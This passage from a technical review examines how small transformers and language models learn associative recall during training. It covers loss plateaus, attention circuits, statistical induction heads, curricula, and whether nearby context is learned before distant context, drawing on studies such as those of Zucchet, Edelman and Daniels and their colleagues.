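In the toy model, attention begins to improve well before the loss visibly falls. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports the same in a trained one-layer transformer. The transformer read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. Each answer requires attention to two particular positions, though the task isn't recall. The share of attention on the correct positions rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training. Part of that rise came between updates 50 and 150, when the loss was barely decreasing.

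During the plateau, the model had already learned the easiest part of the task, copying the first number. It mostly repeated itself on the remaining answers. After the first 50 updates, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal vectors at different positions had also become nearly parallel, probably because a head without a clear attention pattern passes much the same mixture of tokens to every position. Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition in early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, so a burst of repetitive output might be a simple sign that a language model hasn't yet learned where to attend.

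They then changed the attention directly. Multiplying it by 10 at the right positions shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. A new model that started with trained attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) learned the rest with no significant plateau. Starting with trained embeddings alone, or with a trained multi-layer perceptron, made little difference.

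Zucchet and colleagues' equations lead to the same asymmetry. In the example with $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, a model with perfect attention from the start needs about 50 units of time to reduce the loss by 80%, and the loss falls smoothly. A model that starts with $W$ already learned but uniform attention needs about 500, and its loss stays flat before it drops. A model that starts with neither needs over 5,000. Most of the plateau therefore comes from learning $W$ and attention at the same time, but learning attention makes its end abrupt.

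The same seems to be true of facts stored in a model's weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a plateau during which the model builds the attention circuits it needs to extract a fact about a person. When the model was given attention patterns from after the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The evidence for the induction circuit is more mixed. In the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, perfect attention to the previous token made little difference on its own.

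### A jump in the amount of data

The accounts so far describe how learning unfolds over time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the final solution depends on the number of training sequences. Its one-layer, one-head model must output the previous token at each position. The paper calls the head that does this a copy head, but it plays the role of a previous-token head, not an induction head.

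The theory is Bayesian. It calculates how probable each attention pattern is, given the training data and a prior that favors small weights. The symmetry of the task reduces the possible patterns to mixtures of attending equally to everything and attending only to the previous token.

With ordinary softmax attention, equal attention is the better solution for fewer than about 300 training sequences, and attention to the previous token is better for more. Near 300, both solutions are stable and mixtures of the two are worse than either, so the best solution switches directly from one to the other and the loss drops sharply. This is a first-order phase transition, like the boiling of water.

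Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division that makes the weights sum to one. With very little data, a linear head contributes nothing. Somewhere between 20 and 100 sequences, it starts attending equally to all tokens. This is a second-order transition, in which the new behavior grows continuously from zero. Attention to the previous token then gradually replaces equal attention over several hundred sequences, with no further transition. Networks trained with Adam closely matched the predictions for both types of attention.

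Lavie and colleagues conclude that the emergence of a softmax copy head is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", because nothing changes before the threshold. That conclusion is too strong for training over time, because a network with more than enough data still needs many updates to find the better solution, and its attention can improve gradually during those updates. Gopalani and Hu's model also used linear attention and still improved abruptly, so a smooth dependence on the amount of data doesn't rule out a jump during training. Even when the loss curve gives no warning, the threshold can be estimated from the set-up, since the theory includes a formula for it. The threshold grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$ for sequences of $L$ tokens.

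The theory might still matter for language models. Each update uses new text, so the amount of data and the training time grow together, and the two kinds of jump would be hard to tell apart. So far the theory covers only one half of the recall circuit, and Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model as the natural next step.

### Could the jump be an artefact of the measure?

The jump would be an artefact only if recall improved steadily while the chosen measure stayed flat. Accuracy can stay flat in this way, and so can a continuous measure such as the probability of the right token. Suppose a model chooses between 50,000 tokens, and the log-odds of the right one rise at a constant rate from chance to even odds. The probability stays below 1% for the first 57% of the rise and below 10% for the first 80%, so a plot of probability would show a late jump.

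This affects how to read *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size, on tasks such as completing a repeated string. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so a rise that took several hundred updates would look instantaneous even on a better scale.

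Their stronger evidence comes from taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserting them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement. In the string task, two of these heads had changed between the two checkpoints from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern. The recovery suggests that the rest of the earlier model could use the right attention patterns before its heads produced them, as in the toy model, where $W$ starts learning first.

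The jump came at very different points in training depending on the seed. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to complete the string, but some of the smaller ones never did. This could still be consistent with the finding that previous-token heads form at similar checkpoints whatever the seed. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task and counted it as solved only when the model ranked the right token first, so a model could have a working circuit for some time before it solved that prompt.

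The toy model is the clearest evidence that a jump can be real. Its loss is a squared error with no threshold, yet it stays almost flat for 90% of the plateau. Even the score gap $\Delta a$, which doesn't go through the softmax, rises more in the last tenth of the plateau than in all the time before. Only $w$ grows fairly steadily from the first update. The ability to do the task therefore appears suddenly, but a researcher who knew which weights to measure could predict it.

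Averaging the loss over many patterns can also hide the jump in each one. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each from its own set of three input bits. The model learned the output bits in separate jumps, and their order changed with the random seed. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which attention heads first compete for the dominant pattern and then specialize one after another. If a language model learns thousands of patterns this way, its total loss can look smooth. Recall is an exception because its jump is visible even in the total loss.

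### Starting with short lists

If models spend most of the plateau discovering the circuit, a model that discovers it on short lists should adapt quickly to long ones. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained softmax transformers with two layers and one head on lists drawn from 4,096 keys and 4,096 values. When training started with four pairs, none of three runs learned the task within 100,000 updates. All three got stuck on a partial solution.

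Brösamle then trained the same small transformers on an easy-to-hard curriculum, which started with two pairs and doubled the number each time the model got a whole test batch right. Successful stages typically took a few thousand updates each, and the models eventually recalled lists of 4,096 pairs almost perfectly. The models that failed with four pairs therefore had enough capacity for a thousand times as many.

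The failure with four pairs also shows the limits of Zucchet and colleagues' power law. For four pairs and a vocabulary of about 8,200 tokens, it predicts a plateau of about 15,000 updates. Their transformers had four layers with four heads each, and a model with a single head per layer is less likely to start with a head that points in a useful direction. Other differences, such as how the models represented position, may also have contributed.

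Another way around the problem is to train on a mixture of list lengths instead of using a curriculum, as Brösamle notes some earlier experiments did. This presumably works because the short lists provide a strong early signal. Changing the form of attention can also help. In stick-breaking attention, each head goes backwards from the current token and gives each position a share of the remaining attention. These models learned lists of eight pairs without a curriculum. One likely reason is that they start with about half of their attention on the previous token, whatever the list's length, so half of the recall circuit is partly in place before training begins.

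Curricula also help models without attention. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, studied recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. The networks had to recall one of four pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. Gradually lengthening that stretch during training raised the share of successful seeds from one in ten to seven in ten. On the longest sequences, of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the stretch grew on a fixed schedule, and all six succeeded when it grew only while accuracy held up.

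## Which abilities come before recall from a label?

Before a model can recall the right item, it often uses the context in a cruder way. In the list tasks of Reddy and of Singh and colleagues, models guessed among the labels in the list before they could pick the one that went with the cue. Experiments with random sequences show such stages more clearly, because each stage corresponds to a strategy that researchers can write down and compare with the model's predictions.

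### Token counts before pair counts

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, 2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Each training sequence came from a new chain, usually over two or three different tokens, with randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to work them out from the context.

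This is a statistical version of recall, because several tokens can follow the current one and the best prediction depends on how often each has done so. If token $j$ has followed token $i$ in the context $c_{ij}$ times, out of $N_i$ transitions from $i$, and there are $k$ different tokens, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Take the sequence

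> 1 2 1 2 1 1 2 1

The current token is 1. The four earlier 1s were followed by 2 three times and by 1 once, so the estimate for 2 is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. A model that only counted tokens would instead favor 1, which makes up five of the eight tokens.

The two-layer transformers learned three strategies in order of complexity. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the context, and finally predicted from how often each token had followed the current one. Before they learned the third strategy, the loss stayed close to what token counting alone would achieve, and then it dropped quickly. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. One-layer transformers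 never learned the third strategy.

When the next token depended on the two before it, the models went through four stages. They first gave every token equal probability, then predicted from counts of single tokens, then from counts of pairs, and finally from counts of triples.

Michaelov and colleagues found that language models also learn statistics of short token sequences before those of longer ones (cited in Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*). Those statistics describe the training text as a whole, so the model can store them in its weights. But in the Markov chain task, the model has to get even the token counts from its context, so a model can use its context long before it can recall anything from a cue.

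### Do simpler solutions delay recall?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether token counting helps or hinders learning to count pairs by varying how much the token counts helped predict the next token. At one extreme, every token was equally common in the long run, so counting them was no better than guessing. (A two-token chain has this property if both tokens are equally likely to repeat.) Models trained on these chains learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This is good evidence that token counting delays pair counting.

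Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why a model might get stuck at a simpler solution. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\langle p_\theta - p_\tau,\ \nabla \log p_\theta\right\rangle\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $p_\tau$ gives the true probabilities and the average is over all chains and sequences. The first factor is the model's error. The second is the effect that a small change in the weights would have on the prediction. Learning stops if the two cancel out on average, even when the individual errors are large.

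Suppose a sequence contains only the tokens x and y, and the next token is x 80% of the time after x and 40% of the time after y. Two thirds of all tokens are then x, so a model that only counts tokens gives x a probability of about 67% at every position. This is 13 points too low after x and 27 points too high after y, but x is twice as common as y, so the errors average to zero. If a small change in the weights has the same effect whichever token came last, the improvement after one token cancels the harm after the other.

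The model would have to treat the two cases differently to do better, which requires both attention steps of the recall circuit. A small change to either step has little effect while the other is inactive.

Varre and colleagues prove that this happens for a simplified two-layer transformer. They construct weights that make the model predict from only the last few tokens, although the right answer also depends on earlier ones, and show that the gradient at these weights approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention gets sharper. They call such weights near-stationary points. Training can eventually leave them because of random noise in the updates or because the loss surface curves downwards in some direction.

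The proof assumes infinitely long sequences, but the experiments showed the expected pattern with sequences of only 32 tokens. The next token depended on the two before it, and the first layer had two heads. On the first plateau, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. One head then switched to the token two places back, and the model began to predict from both tokens.

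The proof identifies places where training can slow down, but it doesn't show whether training reaches them or how long it stays there. It also can't explain why the heads learned the previous token before the one two places back, because similar reasoning applies to a model that uses only the more distant token, and neither token is more informative in this data.

It also doesn't fully explain why learning was faster when token counts were useless, since the theorem doesn't require the counts to be informative. Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simpler linear model suggests another cause. The first gradient step moves the matching weights in the right direction, but it makes the first layer favor the current token over the previous one, which pushes the model towards counting tokens. When the counts carry no information, this strong preference for the current token disappears. A simpler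 solution can therefore delay recall both by moving the weights in the wrong direction and by leaving them where the gradient is small.

The analysis also predicts that as the first layer learns to attend to the previous token, it will start to favor tokens three, five or any other odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. The real transformers showed this pattern shortly before the loss dropped, so it might be an early sign that the circuit is forming, at least in this task.

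### Stages that a model can skip

If simpler solutions develop because they lower the loss, they shouldn't develop when they barely lower it. *Beyond Induction Heads* offers a good test. Its two-layer model learned 64 classes of items, each with a different label under each of three tasks. The input showed four labeled items, all from the same task, and then a new item to label. The model usually couldn't copy the right label from the context, so it had to infer which task applied and combine that with what it had stored in its weights.

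While the model still ignored the context, it reached 30–40% accuracy, roughly what guessing among three tasks would give. It reached about 75% when it used only the labels and not yet their pairings with items.

It is surprising that labels alone help so much, but they let the model rule out wrong answers. Consider a simpler version with two tasks and $K$ classes, where no two classes share a label within a task. The new item has one possible label under each task. If one of those labels appears in the context, it already belongs to another item, so the other label must be right. The wrong label belongs to one of the $K-1$ other classes, and four of these appear in the context, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. The model has to guess in the remaining cases, which gives an accuracy of

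$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the attention patterns of this stage matched the predictions almost exactly.

The formula also predicts that the label-only stage should disappear when there are many classes, because the labels then rarely rule anything out. In the version with three tasks, models with 128 or 256 classes went straight from ignoring the context to using the full pairings. Models with 32 classes tended to skip the stage of ignoring the context instead. When the items varied more within each class, which made them harder to memorize, models skipped the label-only stage. With the most variation, they also skipped the stage of ignoring the context.

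The order of abilities depends on the data as well as on the model. Cruder strategies come first if they help early in training, but they don't seem to be necessary for forming the final circuit. With only one task, accuracy rose in a single phase.

A model can also go through stages that its accuracy doesn't show. In a model with two heads per layer, accuracy rose fairly smoothly because one head settled on a circuit that ignored the context while the other developed one that used the pairings. The second head still went through the label-only pattern, at around update 30,000. Language models have many more heads, so a smooth accuracy curve is weak evidence that an ability developed without intermediate stages.

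### Resuming a labeled sequence

In these tasks, the stages are different strategies for making the same prediction. Daniels and colleagues designed a task that separates two easily confused abilities. One is finding the right earlier material from a label, and the other is continuing that material once it has begun.

Each sequence in their task consists of vectors with five entries, which they call states. A random orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, turns each state into the next:

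$$x_{i+1} = U x_i$$

Each matrix $U$ defines a system. The model isn't given $U$, but six successive states are enough to calculate it exactly and predict every later state perfectly.

A training input interleaves segments from up to 25 systems. A label opens each segment and another closes it, and a system resumes exactly where it stopped. With round brackets as the labels for system A and curly brackets for system B, an input might begin

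> ( a₁ a₂ a₃ ) { b₁ b₂ b₃ b₄ } ( a₄ a₅ a₆ )

When the second round bracket opens, the model should predict a₄. It has to use the bracket as a cue to find the last state of system A, then apply A's matrix to it. This goes beyond ordinary associative recall, because the model can't copy a₄, which has not appeared before. The labels change from one input to the next, so the model can't memorize what they refer to.

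The main model had 2.42 million parameters and trained on batches of 512 inputs, each 251 positions long. In the tests, it read ten states from each of several systems, then a label, and then the next ten states of the system with that label. The measure was the squared error of each prediction, which is about 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

The abilities developed in this order:

| Ability | How it developed |
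|---|---|
| Predicting the first system in the input | Gradually, with no jump |
| Starting afresh on a new system | From about 2 million examples (3,900 updates), and good by about 4 million |
| Continuing a resumed sequence after seeing one of its states | Early, well before recall from the label |
| Predicting the first state of a resumed sequence from its label | Abruptly, after 10 million examples (about 20,000 updates) |

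The last ability appeared at about 15 million examples when the context contained one system and closer to 25 million when it contained five. With two systems, the error on the second state of the resumed segment was only about 0.02 by 20 million examples.

The gap is surprising because the label is enough to identify the system. A model that can use the labels should predict the second state as well as the first, or only slightly better.

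Recall from the label appeared late even when the context held only one system. The model then had no systems to choose between, so picking the right one can't have been the only difficulty. A model that ignores labels also can't tell whether a segment is new or resumed, and if it is new, the best guess for its first state is zero. The model may therefore have had to learn what a repeated label means before it could use even the only stored sequence.

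### Does the model use the label or the states?

Daniels and colleagues consider two explanations of how the model continues a resumed sequence. The model could recall the system from the label and keep applying that system's matrix, or it could ignore the label and identify the system from the states. For example, after seeing a₄, a model can check which earlier system would have produced that state, then use that system to predict a₅.

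These explanations make different predictions when the label is misleading or the states are uninformative. Daniels and colleagues tested a trained model on four kinds of altered input:

| Change to the input | First state after the label | Later states |
|---|---|---|
| The label belongs to a different segment in the context | Error rises sharply, at the stage of training where it would normally fall | Almost unaffected |
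| The label is right, but all the systems lead to the same next state | Improves at the usual time | Error on the second state stays near 1, and later states are much worse than usual |
| The label is new, but the states resume an old segment | Error stays near 1 | Accurate until about 30 million examples, then much worse |
| The label belongs to an old segment, but the states come from a new system | Prediction follows the misleading label | Same as with the correct, new label |

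Swapping the label for a wrong one shows that the first prediction depends on the label. The better the model gets at using labels, the more a wrong label worsens this prediction. The swap has little effect on predictions of later states, so the model must be identifying the system from the states.

The most revealing test used synchronized systems. Daniels and colleagues chose one state at random and calculated backwards from it, so that every sequence in the context would lead to that state next. Seeing that state therefore doesn't reveal which system has resumed. The label does reveal this, but the model still failed to predict the second state, with an error near 1 instead of the usual 0.01. So the model had learned to use the label for one prediction but could not use it for the next.

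The model also wasn't an ideal reasoner about the states. The transition between the first two states of the synchronized segment is enough to identify the system, but the model's predictions for the third state were still much worse than usual.

For the first 30 million training examples, the model accurately continued the old sequence even when the segment had an unseen label. Shortly after it learned to recall from labels, it began to treat such a segment at least partly as a new sequence. A label can therefore affect later predictions by signaling a new sequence, even though the model can't use it to select a system for those predictions.

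Each explanation is right for only part of the task. The model recalls from the label to predict the first state, and after that it relies mainly on the states. Averaging over the whole resumed segment would hide this difference and make the ability to recall from a label seem to appear much earlier than it does.

### Why does the label come last?

Daniels and colleagues suggest that the earlier mechanism delays a better one by reducing how much the model would gain from learning it. Once the model can identify a system from its states, it predicts most of each segment well, so using the label would improve little except the first prediction. Token counting causes a similar delay in Markov chains.

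The first predictions after a system resumes are also rare. An input with two systems has about five segments on average, so only about three of its 251 positions require the model to resume a system from its label. So few positions would provide little training signal even without a competing mechanism. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change how often segments resume without changing how informative the states are.

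Daniels and colleagues used edge pruning to test whether the two abilities depend on different parts of the network. They removed connections between the model's components while trying to preserve its performance on one task, and did this separately for the first and second states of a resumed segment, with five systems in the context.

| Network | Connections | Error on first state | Error on second state |
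|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pruned for the first state | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned for the second state | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two pruned networks shared no connections, and each did far worse on the other's task. Both results support the idea of separate mechanisms. The cross-task errors are stronger evidence than the lack of overlap, because a large network often contains several sets of connections that can produce the same result, and pruning might keep a different one each time.

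The evidence is preliminary. Daniels and colleagues pruned a model from an earlier training run, which drew its matrices from a different distribution, and they used only one arrangement of systems, with no separate test set. The smaller network also had some ability to predict the first state, since its error there was 0.32, well below 1.

In models of four sizes, the second-state prediction began to improve sharply when the average loss on held-out inputs had fallen to just over 0.1, and the first-state prediction when it had fallen to about 0.065. The main exception was one of the smallest models, which learned to recall the first state at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did. Loss was a more consistent guide to the order than the number of training examples needed, which varied with model size and batch size.

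The shared loss threshold might mainly reflect how much of the training data requires recall, so it doesn't show that reaching a certain loss causes recall to appear. A model that has learned everything except recall from labels still makes large errors on the first state of every resumed segment, so its loss will level off at about the same value whatever its size. The loss might then fall further only once recall develops.

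### A check with translation prompts

Daniels and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B to see whether language models also learn to continue a task before they can start it from a label. They gave the model two translated sentences, with X before each original and Y before each translation, then a third original and another Y. They measured accuracy on the first and second tokens of the translation. The paper describes the task as translation from English to Spanish, but its sample prompts go from Spanish to English.

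Accuracy on the first token stayed low and then jumped at around 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher before the jump and improved more gradually. When the labels were "Spanish" and "English" instead of X and Y, the first token became much easier to predict and the accuracy gap between the two tokens disappeared.

This control matters because the first word of a translation could be harder to predict than the next. With informative labels, the same model could start the same translations, so it already had the necessary vocabulary and grammar, and its difficulty was in inferring from two examples what Y meant.

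In another test, Daniels and colleagues replaced the final Y with Z, a label that had not appeared in the prompt. Accuracy on the second token hardly changed, which suggests that the model didn't need the label once the translation had begun. Accuracy on the first token fluctuated widely between checkpoints, which they couldn't explain. A new label has no clearly correct continuation, so errors on the first token are hard to interpret.

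In the translation prompt, as in the toy task, the label has an arbitrary meaning that the model must infer from the context, and the first correct token provides another clue to what the model should do. After "They", for instance, the text should obviously continue in English.

In other respects, it tests something quite different:

- **There is nothing to select.** The toy model has to find one of several stored sequences, whereas the prompt contains only one task and Y always introduces a translation.
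- **The answer isn't in the context.** The model translates a new sentence with knowledge from its weights. Daniels and colleagues themselves classify this as task recognition, which means identifying a familiar task from examples.
- **The first token gives away part of the answer.** It reveals the output language and the start of the sentence, so ordinary language modeling can help with the second token.

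The timing also suggests that OLMo-2 7B could recall a repeated pairing long before the jump, when it became able to infer the meaning of Y. It processed about 4 million tokens per step, so 50,000 steps is roughly 200 billion tokens. Recall in the Pythia models was largely in place after only a few billion, and differences between the models probably don't account for so large a gap.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that starting a task from an arbitrary label can develop later than continuing it, but much weaker evidence about when language models learn to recall a particular item from a label. It used only one model and 100 sentences per checkpoint, so small differences between checkpoints may be due to chance. A closer test of recall would put several labeled sequences in the same prompt and ask the model to resume one of them.

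### Copying and retrieval among other abilities

Liu and colleagues tested a much wider range of abilities, using 91 tasks and open models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simpler operations, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals.

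They dated each ability to the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, usually 80%. The general order was similar in all the models:

1. Copying a string such as "gTpigTHK" came first, with simple coreference (working out who "she" refers to) also early.
2. Simple string operations and the extraction of facts from a short passage came next.
3. Changes of word form, translation, logic and simple world knowledge mostly followed.
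4. Arithmetic with several steps and more complex reasoning came last.

Models tended to learn retrieval tasks, which they can solve mainly by finding something in the prompt, before tasks that need knowledge from the weights or several steps of reasoning. This fits the early onset of recall in language models. But retrieval tasks don't all require the same ability. Copying a string requires reproducing material in order, and extracting a fact requires connecting a question such as "Who received the apples?" with a differently worded sentence. Both are more complex than giving the token that followed a repeated cue.

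The suite also includes two memory tests that are closer to associative recall. In one, the model reads 30 word-number pairs and must give the number for a word such as "coat". In the other, it reads 30 full names and must give the first name for a surname. Liu and colleagues don't mention these tests in the general order they describe, so the fact that copying comes early doesn't show that models could also recall from long lists of pairs.

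To measure how stable the order was, they ranked the tasks by date for each model and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was .81 over 45 pairs of models, ranging from .64 to .93. (The text mentions nine models, but the table of correlations has ten, which is the number needed for 45 pairs.) The lowest correlation was between Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B, which differ greatly in size and training data. Even this correlation is fairly strong, so the order can't depend only on the details of one training run.

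The result depends on how Liu and colleagues define emergence, though. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the average correlation across 36 pairs of models was .86. When they instead dated each ability to the point where a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best accuracy, the average fell to .53 and .50, respectively, and some pairs showed almost no agreement.

They argue that fixed thresholds are more meaningful because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds for dating useful abilities, but they may also make the order look more stable than it is. Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned in a shared last place. If two models both fail at the hardest tasks, their rankings agree on those tasks, which raises the correlation without adding information about timing.

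Combined tasks also sometimes emerged before their components. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task emerged no earlier than either component, as expected. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved giving the first letter of a word or phrase, so the format of that task may have made it unexpectedly difficult. Performance on a simple test doesn't always show whether a model can carry out the same operation as part of another task.

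The checkpoints are typically tens of billions of tokens apart, while recall in Pythia took only a few billion. The earliest abilities (copying, retrieval from a cue and simple coreference) could therefore have emerged in almost any order before the second checkpoint. Testing whether the stages seen in Markov chains also occur in large language models would require running the same tests on checkpoints from the first few billion tokens.

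## Is nearby context recalled before distant context?

Language models generally learn to use nearby context before distant context. It is much less clear that they learn to recall nearby pairings first. In the most direct experiment so far, a model learned to continue a nearby sequence before a distant one. When it had to recall a sequence from its label, it showed no sign of this order, and by the end of training it did better with distant sequences.

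### Two expectations

An induction head searches by content, which suggests that distance shouldn't matter. As soon as the head can find a match 5 tokens back, it should also be able to find one 500 tokens back.

*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about a simpler task, in which the model reads a list and then judges whether a given item was on it. The argument is that attention should peak sharply on the matching item wherever it is in the list, apart from interference from position encodings. The transformer tested made no errors, so its accuracy couldn't show whether position had an effect.

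Position encodings are one reason to expect nearby context to come first. Attention takes no account of word order by itself, so most models add a vector for each position or rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Either method can make a head's scores fall with distance. Suppose a match gains a score of $m$ from its content and loses $\beta$ for each token of distance. The attention on a match $d$ tokens back is then

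$$\alpha = \frac{e^{m-\beta d}}{e^{m-\beta d}+Z}$$

where $Z$ is the combined weight of all the other positions. The match gets half of the attention when $m = \beta d + \ln Z$. As training increases $m$, nearby matches reach this point first. Distant matches reach it later, and once $m$ is large the difference hardly matters.

The delay between nearby and distant recall could be too short to notice. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the score gap grew by about 2 between 90% and 99% of the way through the plateau. With $\beta = 0.005$, an extra 400 tokens of distance would lower a match's score by 2. If recall develops in a similar way, distant recall would lag by less than a tenth of the plateau's length, and the two would seem to appear together if checkpoints were widely spaced.

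The training text also gives models far more practice at recalling nearby pairings than distant ones. A sequence of $C$ tokens has only $C-d$ positions from which a model can look back $d$ tokens. With 1,024 tokens, that is 1,014 positions for a distance of 10 but only 24 for a distance of 1,000. Recently mentioned things are also more likely to come up again, and *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier research that found this pattern in sources such as news articles and emails.

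### What else changes with distance

Competing items can also delay recall, and their effect is easy to confuse with that of distance. In the equation above, every position the head can attend to adds to $Z$. If distance has no effect ($\beta = 0$) and all the other positions have a score of 0, a match needs a score of 3.9 to get half of the attention among 50 positions, and 6.9 among 1,000. Recall should therefore emerge later in long inputs even if distance doesn't matter. Within a single input, though, nearby and distant pairings have the same number of competitors.

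Many experiments change both the number of pairs and their distance from the cue. When Zucchet and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a list, the plateau became almost five times as long, but the average pair was also about twice as far from the cue.

Distance can also be confused with absolute position, because recall distance is the cue's position minus the pairing's position. If the cue always comes at the end of a fixed-length input, a more distant pairing is always nearer the start. The start is unusual because many heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Moving only the pairing therefore can't separate an effect of distance from an effect of being near the start.

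### Nineteen segments at ten checkpoints

Daniels and colleagues measured the effect of distance during training on their task, in which a model resumes one of several labeled sequences. The context contained 19 segments of ten states each. The sequence the model must resume is the needle, and the 19 segments together are the haystack.

Each segment takes up 12 positions, including its opening and closing labels. When the final label appears, the nearest needle's last state is 2 positions back and the most distant needle's is 218 positions back. Every needle has 18 competitors, so the amount of competition can't explain differences between them.

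The researchers compared the errors for all 19 needle positions at ten checkpoints:

| State after the label | Early pattern | By about 32 million examples | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No near-first pattern reported | Most distant needles begin to improve | Better for distant needles |
| Second | Better for near needles, after about 4 million examples | Most distant needles begin to improve | Slightly better for the nearest needle |
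| Third | Same as for the second state | Most distant needles begin to improve | No trend described |
| Seventh and eighth | Better for near needles, the earliest trend to develop | Still better for near needles | Still better for near needles |

With 512 examples per update, 4 million examples is about 8,000 updates and 32 million is about 62,000.

The early advantage of near needles appeared only for states after the first, which the model can predict without the label. The first state requires recall from the label, and for it the researchers report no stage at which near needles were ahead. The evidence that nearby context comes first therefore applies to continuing a sequence, not to recalling it from a cue.

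Recall from the label ended up better for distant needles, which is surprising because the model saw few of them in training. Training inputs had only 251 positions, so a needle could be 218 positions back only when a sequence resumed in the last 30 or so. The model also rarely had to choose among 19 earlier systems (less than 1% of the time).

A possible explanation is that the model learns sequences more accurately near the start of the input, since it reads the first segment with nothing before it to interfere. Even without any recall, the finished model's predictions of the sixth to eighth states of a new segment got slowly worse as more segments came before it. A distant needle might therefore be easier to use because the model has a better estimate of its rule, which could outweigh any disadvantage of being far away. The test can't separate the effect of a better estimate from the effect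 of distance because the final label always came at the same position.

The results come from a single training run of one small model. Recall from the label improved abruptly, so ten checkpoints are too few to rule out a brief stage in which the label allowed recall from nearby context but not yet from distant context.

### Does a larger haystack delay recall?

Recall began later with five systems than with one, after about 25 million examples instead of 15 million. Either competition or distance could explain the delay. The needle was always the first segment in these tests, so going from one system to five added four competitors and also moved the needle's last state from 2 to 50 positions back.

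The delay seems more likely to come mostly from having to choose a sequence at all than from the extra distance. If distance were the cause, larger haystacks should have delayed recall further, but Daniels and colleagues found that recall emerged earliest with one system and that its onset then levelled off as the haystack grew. At the end of training, the error on the first state was also about 0.015 whether the haystack held one system or 19, although the needle's distance ranged from 2 to 218 positions.

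The later states again behaved differently, with the finished model's errors on them increasing steadily as the haystack grew. A larger haystack puts the needle farther away, but it also contains more systems to confuse with the right one if the model identifies systems from their states. This result therefore doesn't show whether distance or the number of systems matters.

### Tokens that need more context

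Evidence from real text favors the near-first order more clearly, but it covers more than recall. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the losses of individual tokens in a fixed set of validation texts. Their main run over training steps used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The loss on a typical token stayed roughly level, dropped within a fairly short period and then levelled off again. They described this with a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

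$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda(t-\tau)\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{post}}$ is the loss after the drop, $\Delta$ is the size of the drop and $\lambda$ is its steepness. The learning time $\tau$ is the middle of the drop.

They measured how much context each token needs by shortening the context to the smallest amount that still gave 90% of the model's full-context performance. They call this amount the token's dependency length. If a surname is predictable only because it appeared 300 tokens earlier, its dependency length is about 300. If it also appeared 20 tokens earlier and that is enough to predict it, its dependency length is about 20.

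The average learning time rose steadily with dependency length, from tokens that needed only a little context to those that needed more than 256 tokens of it. Models therefore learn to predict tokens that depend on nearby context before those that depend on distant context.

But a long context can help in many ways that don't involve recalling a pairing. It might reveal the topic of an article, the style of a program or the assumptions of a proof. A model may take longer to learn to use such information because it is more complex, not because it is farther away.

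Other differences between tokens could produce the trend. Wang and colleagues found that models learned rare tokens later than common ones, and code and reasoning later than books and general web text. Tokens that need a long context may be rarer overall, or they may appear more often in code. The researchers compared learning times by domain, frequency and dependency length separately, so the results don't show how much of the delay would remain among otherwise similar tokens.

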